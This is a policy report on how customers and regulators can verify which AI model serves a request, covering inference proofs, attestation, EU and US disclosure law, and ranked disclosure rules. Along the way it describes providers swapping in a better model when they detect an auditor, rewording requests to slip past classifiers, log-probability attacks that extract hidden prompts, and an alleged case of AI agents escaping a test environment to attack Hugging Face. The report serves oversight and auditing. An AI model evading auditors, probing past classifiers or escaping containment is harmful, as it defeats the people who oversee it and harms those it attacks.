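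**Routers.** If every answer carried a proof, a switch to another model would be obvious, because the proof would match a different commitment. The proof would not show whether the router had followed the provider's published policy. Proofs take too much computation to attach to every answer, and Song suggests proving at most 1% of them. The provider must commit to its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove, or it could switch models on all the others.

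**Classifiers.** When a classifier blocks a request before the main model runs, the main model produces no output to prove. FlashProve-Next's proof of the main model does not cover external classifiers or summaries written by another model. Song suggests that providers make a separate commitment for each of these models. A customer could then check that a particular classifier had flagged a request, but not whether its decision was reasonable.

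**Tools and agents.** *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to an agent's whole run, which can include many model calls. For one coding assistant, the proof took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check. Proofs of inference can't establish that a web page or database returned true information, and Song also leaves that problem out of scope.

A provider could commit to a poor model from the start. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which many of the secret weights are zero or follow a simple pattern. The model looks large but needs little computation, and its proofs are still valid.

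Attestation could cover more of the product than a proof of the weights could, because the signed report can include any software on the protected machine. If the router, the system prompt and the classifiers all ran on that machine, a change to any of them would change a hash. But customers could interpret the new hash only if the company let someone inspect the software, including classifiers and prompts it may want to keep secret.

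## What must providers disclose about the whole system today?

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the EU, California and New York don't require a provider to tell customers which model answered a request. EU officials can demand a fairly full description of the largest companies' products but must keep it confidential. The state laws require public reports, but these deal with catastrophic risks and needn't mention a router used to save money.

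| Rules | Status | Parts around the model | Changes after release | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Apply now | Only how the model connects to other software | Developer must update its documents | Officials on request, and companies that build on the model |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Apply now | System architecture, "where applicable" | Developer must update its documents | Officials on request |
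| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies since August 2026 | None | None | Users |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | All software components | Yes | Officials, with a shorter version for business users |
| California's SB 53 | Applies since January 2026 | Only safeguards against catastrophic risk | Only "substantially modified" models | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | As in California | Similar to California | The public |
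| US framework for access before release | Voluntary | Unknown | Unknown | The federal government |

### The EU's rules for models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, separately from the AI systems that companies build with them. Routers, retrieval layers and system prompts are parts of a system, so the duties for models mostly don't cover them.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out those duties. A developer must keep technical documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also give some documentation to companies that build products on the model. The only document it must publish is a summary of the training content.

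The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what a model's developer must tell companies that build on the model. The list includes the model's architecture and size, the versions of relevant software, and how the model interacts with software outside it. The last item could cover a classifier that the developer runs in front of its endpoint, but the annex doesn't mention classifiers, so a developer could interpret the item more narrowly.

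The Act requires more documentation for models with systemic risk, those capable enough that their harms could spread widely across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, their developers must document "how software components build or feed into each other". That would naturally include a router, but the duty applies only "where applicable", and a developer might argue that the router is part of its chat product, not the model.

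These rules mostly don't cover resellers. A gateway that passes requests to someone else's model is probably not the model's provider, so it would not have to write the model's documentation.

### The Code of Practice

Most large developers demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek aren't on the list, but the Act still applies to models they offer in the EU, so they must show compliance another way.

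The code includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* for the documentation that Article 53 requires. The form has fields for the model's name and versions, any earlier model it was built from, its training data and its energy use. The AI Office can get the number of parameters to two significant figures, while companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The form has no field for a router, a safety classifier, a retrieval layer, a system prompt or the numerical precision of the weights.

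One field, "model authenticity", nearly addresses the problem of substitution. It is for evidence of where the model came from, such as a hash if people can download the model, or the endpoint's address if the company sells it as a service. An address is weak evidence because the provider can change the model behind it. Officials can request this evidence. The companies that build on the model have the most practical use for it, but the form doesn't make it available to them.

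The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), copied in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, requires signatories to update the form when the relevant facts change, including for new versions of the same model, and to keep old copies for ten years. An official could therefore compare two copies and find that a company had retrained a model under an unchanged name. The comparison wouldn't reveal a new system prompt, because the form doesn't cover prompts. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing the form, but they must normally answer a business customer's request for further necessary information within 14 days.

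The safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, goes further. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must be able to give the AI Office a detailed description of their safety measures and of how the model fits into AI systems, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". OpenAI knows how its own router works, so the AI Office could ask it for an explanation, but OpenAI may know nothing about a router run by a company that resells its models.

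The chapter also defines "model" broadly enough to include versions with different safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count as two versions of one model. If a change seriously undermines a company's case that the risks are acceptable, the company must update its risk report, and it must do so before release if the change is deliberate. Giving a model new tools could require an update, but switching to a cheaper quantized copy probably wouldn't, because a slightly less capable model is rarely more dangerous.

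The AI Office receives these reports with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public gets at most a summary, from which companies may remove details whose disclosure would weaken a safeguard. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5's invisible safeguard might therefore have been compatible with the code, as long as the company described the safeguard to the AI Office.

### The EU's rules for products

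Article 50 of the AI Act applies to products and requires providers to inform users directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and put a machine-readable mark on generated content. The notice "You are chatting with an AI" satisfies the first duty even if three different models write the answers. The rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and older products had until 2 December to start marking content, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

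The Act requires the most complete system description for high-risk products, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the provider to document the system's version, how its software components fit together, which outside tools it uses and how the provider modified them, and relevant changes over the product's lifetime. This document, which is for officials, would include any router, retrieval layer or classifier.

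An employer that uses the software would get less information. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that cover the product's accuracy, its limitations, how to interpret its logs and any changes the provider had planned when it first assessed the product. That duty wouldn't cover a later switch to a cheaper model that the provider hadn't planned at that point. A provider that rents its model might not even know about a change if the model's developer updates it without notice.

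These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. Ordinary chatbots are usually not high-risk, so most of the products in published audits would remain outside these rules after both dates.

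The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The office can enforce Article 50 against a product if the same company built both the product and its model. ChatGPT and the Claude apps are such products, but for now this power doesn't give their users a right to know which model answered.

### California, New York and the federal government

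California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Models below that threshold are exempt, however widely used. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a public report for each new or "substantially modified" model, with its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

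A classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons might appear in such a report, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose routers, retrieval layers or hidden prompts. It also doesn't require them to disclose most silent changes. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report, and few would be likely to include a new system prompt or a quantized copy. Developers may also redact trade secrets, though they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why.

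SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. A company might break this rule by claiming that a classifier protects all its products against misuse in biology when one product doesn't have it. A false claim that every request goes to the most expensive model wouldn't break the rule unless it also concerned catastrophic risk. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

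New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version adopts California's thresholds and much of its wording on public reports. It also creates an office that can issue regulations, possibly including further publication requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency", so the office might be able to require more information about routers or classifiers without a new law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and customers can't sue under the act.

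Both laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so the public can't tell whether officials examine a whole product or only its model. Officials also can't use access before release to detect a router that a company adds later.

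### Selling one model under another's name

Consumer-protection laws apply to products of every kind, so they can cover model substitution without mentioning it. They generally prohibit claims that would mislead an ordinary customer about something that matters to the purchase. A model's name probably qualifies, since companies charge different prices for different models.

The clearest case would be a reseller like service H in *Real Money, Fake Models*, whose GPT-4o-mini endpoint seemed to run a small Qwen model. If it did, the product's name was false. The reseller might say that its supplier had deceived it, but a claim can mislead customers even if the seller believed it. Fingerprints alone might not prove the substitution. A regulator could demand the reseller's records if it could find the operator, but most of the services in that study had unidentified operators.

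Quantization is less clear, because "Llama-3-70B" could mean the original weights or any reasonable copy of them. A customer would have a stronger case if the provider had advertised full precision or used the original's benchmark scores to sell the quantized copy. A customer who complained that DeepSeek had updated the model behind deepseek-chat would have a weak case, because the company publishes those updates and the name doesn't specify a version.

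OpenAI's safety router is an intermediate case. OpenAI could point out that it announced the routing in advance and had a safety reason for it, while subscribers could reply that the router reacted to more topics than the announcement suggested. A court would have to decide whether letting subscribers choose a model from a menu amounts to a promise that the chosen model will answer every message.

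No regulator or court appears to have taken up model substitution in 2025 or 2026. The nearest case is California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, although it had missed signs that AI agents were escaping the test environment. Those agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

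The suit relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. If the court accepts that a company's statements about its safety practices can violate this law, a similar argument could apply to a system card that describes safeguards the product doesn't have. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each misled customer as one violation, a company that sold a substituted model to 10,000 people could owe $25 million. The state's claims are still allegations, and the case is about testing, not about which model customers received.

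### What companies publish voluntarily

Companies often publish far more than the law requires. A short web page could satisfy the basic part of SB 53, but Anthropic published a long system card for Fable 5, a format the law also allows. A system card describes a product as it was around its release, though, so it can soon go out of date.

Changelogs such as DeepSeek's record later changes, but companies decide which ones to include and when to announce them. The prompt history xAI published, for example, was incomplete.

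Some companies put a date in a model's name so that developers can keep using one version while the company releases others. This helps people reproduce experiments, but the date usually refers only to the model. A company could add a classifier to its chat app or rewrite the app's system prompt without changing the dated model.

A label on each response is more useful to someone who suspects that the provider has switched models. Anthropic's apps and endpoint provide one, and ChatGPT began showing a notice in at least some cases after the dispute over its safety router. These labels are voluntary, so a company can remove them or offer them in only some products.

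Anthropic's documents for Fable 5 are unusually detailed, but they still leave gaps:

| Part of the product | What the documents reveal | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answered | A label in the apps and a model field in endpoint responses | Any way for an outsider to verify the label |
| Weights | Mythos 5 has the same ones | Their number and numerical precision |
| Classifiers | The subjects they cover and the fallback models | The exact point at which they flag a request |
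| Refusals | A category, such as "cyber" or "bio", though it can be empty | Why a particular harmless question triggered a classifier |
| Added text | Anthropic may add tokens to a request without billing for them | What those tokens say |
| Changes | An August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing | Whether there were other changes that Anthropic didn't announce |

Because Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, the AI Office can ask it for the number of parameters in a model and a detailed description of the classifiers. Numerical precision isn't on the code's form, so the AI Office would have to ask for it separately. Customers can't demand any of this from Anthropic under the AI Act unless they build their own products on the model, and even then they would get only a range for its size.

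## Which disclosures should regulators require?

Regulators could fill many of these gaps without making companies publish their weights or their classifiers' rules. The table ranks eight possible requirements by the strength of the evidence that each would solve a real problem. The order is a judgement that favours measures that have already exposed a switch or change in a commercial product, so someone who worries mainly about catastrophic misuse might put auditors' access first.

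| Rank | Requirement | Who should see it | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model version on every response | Users | Partly | Low |
| 2 | Notice when a request is rerouted | Users | Partly | Low |
| 3 | One log probability per token | Customers of endpoints | Yes, for open-weight models | Low, apart from the risk to trade secrets |
| 4 | Dated changelog | The public, with more detail for regulators | Partly | Moderate |
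| 5 | Protected access for auditors | Auditors and regulators | Only the auditors can | High |
| 6 | Code that marks classifier blocks | Users | Often | Low |
| 7 | Inventory of components | The public in outline, auditors and regulators in full | Only some entries | Moderate |
| 8 | Attestation | Anyone who wants to check | Yes, if someone has inspected the software | A small slowdown, plus the inspections |

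### Labels and rerouting notices

A label with the exact model version lets users see which model wrote an answer, and such labels have worked well so far. The Codex subscriber who suspected a switch in February 2026 confirmed it by reading one field, and metadata also revealed ChatGPT's safety router. A provider's software has to specify which model it is calling, so recording the name takes very little extra work.

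Chat app users rarely look at metadata, so they also need a visible notice when the answer comes from a model other than the one they selected. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes a "route receipt" that could support both the metadata and the notice. It records the model the user requested, the model that answered, and the version that a general model name pointed to at the time. Users could see a short form and auditors a longer one. The receipt leaves out hidden reasoning, the routing logic and any detail that would help someone bypass a safeguard. In Lex's example, it would have shown that gpt-5-chat-safety answered the message to Nexus, but not which words triggered the switch.

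Outsiders can only partly check whether labels are true. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary endpoint access were generally not enough to verify that a company served the model it had evaluated. Equality tests can check the labels on open-weight models and on resellers' endpoints, but not on a developer's own closed model. Auditors can use paired probing to look for unannounced switches, but only on topics they think to try.

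Even a label that nobody can verify would help a regulator, because it is a specific claim about which model wrote an answer. If the company's records later showed that another model had written it, the company couldn't argue that the product's name was ambiguous.

Digital signatures would make labels harder for resellers to fake. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) checked the signatures on videos from three versions of the Seedance model, sold by BytePlus. All 187 files carried a valid signed model name that matched the order. The audit also compared each file's identifier with those of earlier orders, since a seller could otherwise deliver the same signed file twice. These signatures can't show which weights or numerical precision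 produced a video, so a developer could still sign a false label.

*AEX* (2026) proposes something similar for language models, tying each request and its output to a trusted issuer. If OpenAI signed its answers this way, a reseller couldn't attach OpenAI's signature to text from a small Qwen model.

### Classifier blocks and component lists

A code that identifies blocks made by a classifier would show how much a product's safety depends on a component that the company can switch off. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, for example, Pixtral's safety depended heavily on the WildGuard classifier.

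The code should cover only blocks by a classifier. A provider knows when its classifier has stopped a request, but it would have to run another model over every answer to recognise refusals written by the main model. A rule would need to define the code precisely, because even Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about what its stop code covers. Hackett and Garraghan's test could show whether a provider applies the code correctly, though they have tried it only on systems they built.

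An inventory would list each type of component in a product and its purpose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers who see only inputs and outputs don't know which subsystems a product contains, and can't study its input and output filters separately. With an inventory, testers would at least know what to look for. Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's invisible safeguard, but in a very long system card. A one-page inventory would have been easier to find and to compare with other companies'.

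Outsiders could confirm some entries in the inventory, for example by using a planted web page to detect a retrieval layer or timing to detect a cache. They couldn't show that the inventory was complete, because they could easily miss a component that rarely acts. Probably only a leak or an auditor with access to the code would reveal deliberate omissions. This is the main reason the inventory ranks low.

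### What a changelog should contain

Requiring AI developers only to publish a changelog would achieve little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information disclosed. All 13 earned the point for a changelog, but six, including Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Without one, it is harder to tell which version an application is using.

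A useful rule would require companies to disclose the date of each change, the products affected, and whether they changed the weights, their precision, the system prompt or a classifier. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to list two of the three changes that damaged Claude Code in spring 2026. The third was a bug, which Anthropic couldn't have listed before noticing it.

Outside monitoring can complement a changelog. For example, B3IT detected a switch that Together's changelog explained. If a monitor finds a change with no matching entry, a regulator has reason to ask about it. However, monitoring can detect only changes that affect the endpoint.

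The usual objection to requiring a change log is that companies make small changes constantly, so important entries would get lost among trivial ones. Chauvin replies in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine, but that companies should disclose them so users can check that their applications still work. *Silent Updates* suggests a three-part behavioural test for which changes a company must disclose. This would shorten the log, but it could miss important changes if companies measured the behaviour themselves. Anthropic's own evaluations initially missed the faults of both 2025 and 2026.

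A compromise would be for companies to keep two logs. A short public log would cover new weights, lower precision, new classifiers and any other change known to affect answers noticeably. A complete log, which software could generate, would go to regulators on request. For a confidential system prompt, the company could publish the date and a hash of the text. An official who later obtained the prompt could then check that it was the one in use on that date.

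### The case for one log probability per token

Kim and Lee make the most specific proposal for helping outside auditors in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They asked whether an auditor who cannot choose the prompts can tell that an endpoint runs a derivative of a known model. One practical advantage of passive methods like this is that a customer could apply them to ordinary traffic, which contains no test questions for a provider to recognise.

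Their measure, a "sequence-likelihood gap", needs no training. Measures of this kind rely on related models giving similar probabilities to the same text. Suppose an endpoint returns three tokens with log probabilities of −0.2, −1.1 and −0.4, which total −1.7. If the total for the same tokens is −1.8 under a known model and −4.0 under an unrelated one, the known model is more likely to be the ancestor.

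Kim and Lee evaluated 182 model variants in six families. Their screening distinguished descendants from other models with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00, even though the non-descendants came from the same family and were therefore hard to tell apart. The screening failed when the endpoint returned no log probabilities. One log probability per token was the smallest disclosure they tested that made the screening possible, and they recommend it as a minimum standard.

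Kim and Lee describe the result as "triage", not proof, and a calculation supports that description. If the scores of descendants and other models follow two bell curves of equal width, an auditor using a test with an AUROC of 0.85 can catch about 73% of descendants while wrongly flagging 20% of other models. If ten of 100 endpoints are descendants, the auditor would flag about seven correctly and 18 wrongly. At an AUROC close to 1.00, the auditor would make almost no errors.

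The method can't identify the exact derivative or determine which model came from which, so it is more useful to a company looking for unlicensed copies than to a customer checking the exact version. An adversarial system prompt also defeats it, so it works best when the provider isn't trying to hide anything.

Auditors can also trace a model's ancestry without log probabilities. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* compares only the text of answers. In tests on more than 600 models, it found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. Those models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Kim and Lee also accept that text comparisons can work when the auditor knows the prompts. The case for log probabilities is therefore that they make auditing cheaper and possible in more situations.

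Access to log probabilities can save auditors many requests. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows that an auditor can estimate a token's probability by sending the same text repeatedly and counting how often the token comes next. Sixteen attempts per passage were enough to put the passages in roughly the right order. But estimating a probability of 10% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 requests, whereas an endpoint that returns log probabilities gives the figure in one. Log-probability tracking would benefit from the same rule, but it used several tokens' values at each step, so it might be less sensitive with only one.

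Many providers already have the software to return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that all the xAI models they could access, several OpenAI models and many open-weight models offered them. Support among closed models is uneven, though. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) got usable values from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the other closed endpoints it tried rejected the request or returned nothing usable.

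### Log probabilities and trade secrets

Companies have good reason to worry about what log probabilities reveal. Carlini and colleagues used them to measure the hidden dimensions of OpenAI models and to copy the last layer of two of those models. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses log probabilities to recover hidden prompts, which may contain a company's confidential instructions.

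Both attacks need values for many tokens at each step. The prompt attack uses as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, often several thousand. An attacker can still get these values from an endpoint that reports only the most likely token, if it also lets customers raise or lower a token's score. Suppose the most likely token has a log probability of −0.5, and the attacker has to raise another token's score by 3 before the model outputs it. The other token's log probability must then be −3.5. The attacker can find the required increase by halving the range of possible adjustments with each request, which takes about 11 requests for a precision of 0.01 over a range of 20.

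So a regulator could require the log probability of each token in the answer without requiring the score adjustments. Attackers could still estimate other tokens' values by repeated sampling, but this would be slow for unlikely tokens. The rule also needn't let customers get probabilities for text they submit, which is the access that *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes.

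Chauvin particularly wants log probabilities for open-weight models and for models behind the frontier, where theft is not a threat. This seems a sensible place to start. Anyone can already download an open model's weights, so its log probabilities reveal nothing new about them. Auditors can also check the log probabilities against a local copy of the model. The provider's hidden prompt is the main thing left to protect. For leading closed models, a regulator could limit log probabilities to approved auditors until there is better evidence about the risk.

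### Protected access for auditors

Some questions about a product need evidence that ordinary customers can't get. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access, and the last column of this table applies them to a hidden router:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it would reveal about a router |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's requests | Only the switches those requests trigger |
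| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as token probabilities | Better evidence of which model answered |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune | Little, if the access covers only the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, deployment details and internal test results | Its rules, and when the company changed them |

Casper and colleagues make a strong case for using white-box access to find dangerous abilities in a model. To uncover hidden architecture, regulators would usually find documents and code more useful than the weights, since they can't tell Fable 5 from Mythos 5 by the weights.

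*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that regulators should require black-box access as a minimum, because it carries less risk than deeper access and works for any type of model. Its claim that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong, because a provider could recognise an auditor and send the requests to a better model. *Trust from afar* tested this kind of deception on GPT-2, an old, small model. A single test that mixed different kinds of question caught a system that switched models to pass tests made of repeated tokens. Varied questions help, but an auditor should also buy ordinary accounts anonymously and compare their answers with those from the official audit account. *Real Money, Fake Models* didn't contact the resellers during its audit, because they might have changed their endpoints.

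Auditors also need legal protection. Many of their questions look like attacks, so a company could suspend their accounts or accuse them of breaking its terms of service. *Silent Updates* proposes a safe harbour for people who test models for governance purposes. This would place little burden on providers. The rule would have to define who qualifies, though, or attackers could claim the same protection.

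Deeper access costs more and could lead to leaks, but Casper and colleagues describe several precautions. Auditors can run tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or develop their tests on a mock model and let the company run them on the real one. They can also work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules already protect confidential information in financial audits. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

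Attestation could keep each inspection valid for longer. An auditor would examine the router, prompts and classifiers in confidence and publish only a hash of the approved software. Customers could then check that the provider was still running that software. Attestation barely slowed the busy server that Cai and colleagues tested, so the larger burden would be a new inspection after every update. Attestation ranks last because nobody has shown that it would work for a large commercial product that changes every few days. A regulator could try it first where a provider makes a specific promise to a sensitive customer, such as a hospital.

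### Public, confidential or voluntary disclosure

Supporters of public disclosure can point to the fall in the Index's average score, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Scores fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators out of 100 and stricter versions of some others. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024 Amazon promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it reported that it doesn't publicly disclose versioning protocols for their successors, the Nova models.

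IBM scored 95 on the Index and xAI scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it. If so, voluntary disclosure will remain patchy. The Index includes quantization and system prompts, but none of its 100 indicators covers whether a product routes requests between models.

Companies that want fewer disclosures usually cite trade secrets and security. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued that exact figures for training compute, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reverse-engineer its models. These are reasonable grounds for keeping training methods secret, but most of the eight requirements, such as a label that names the model, don't require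 companies to reveal anything about training.

Google also opposed deeper access for auditors. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Input-output testing is poorly suited to components that act on rare requests, since reading a router's rules can reveal a trigger that thousands of test questions would miss.

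The security objection is strongest for safety classifiers. If a product announces every block, an attacker can reword a request until the notice disappears. Publishing a classifier's threshold or training examples would help attackers even more. The best answer is for companies to disclose that a classifier exists, what subjects it covers and when it acts, but share its rules only with auditors and regulators. When a refusal is already obvious, a notice tells an attacker little more. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google both describe how they protect their weights from theft, even though they cite security when withholding other information. This suggests that companies can describe a safeguard in general terms without defeating it.

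That answer doesn't fully work for a safeguard that secretly weakens a model's responses, as Anthropic first planned for Fable 5. Notifying users would make the safeguard easier to probe, as Anthropic argued. But without a notice, customers would get worse responses and not know why, and researchers might publish results that the safeguard had distorted. Anthropic switched to open fallbacks within days, which suggests that it could manage without the secrecy. If a regulator did allow an exception, it could require the company to describe the safeguard to auditors in advance and limit how long the safeguard stayed hidden from users.

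### Small firms and anonymous resellers

New duties would take up a larger share of a small company's time. One company told the Index's researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report, and the seven start-ups scored 36 on average, compared with 46 for the six established firms. Size isn't decisive, though, since two of the start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored 72 and 66, while OpenAI scored 35.

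A regulator could require labels and notices from every seller but reserve audits and full inventories for large companies, as California does with some of its duties. Small sellers shouldn't be exempt from everything, because they include the resellers against which the evidence of substitution is strongest. Labels needn't be expensive for them. *Real Money, Fake Models* found that 11 of the 17 shadow APIs ran on open-source reselling software, mostly One API and its offshoot New API. If the developers of those two programs added a standard label, many resellers could adopt it by updating their software.

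Enforcement would be harder because only one of the 17 services had a valid company registration, and an operator whom officials can't identify has little reason to obey a labelling rule or report honestly. Requiring the large developers to sign their models' answers would avoid part of this problem, since customers could treat a missing signature as a warning even if no regulator found the reseller.
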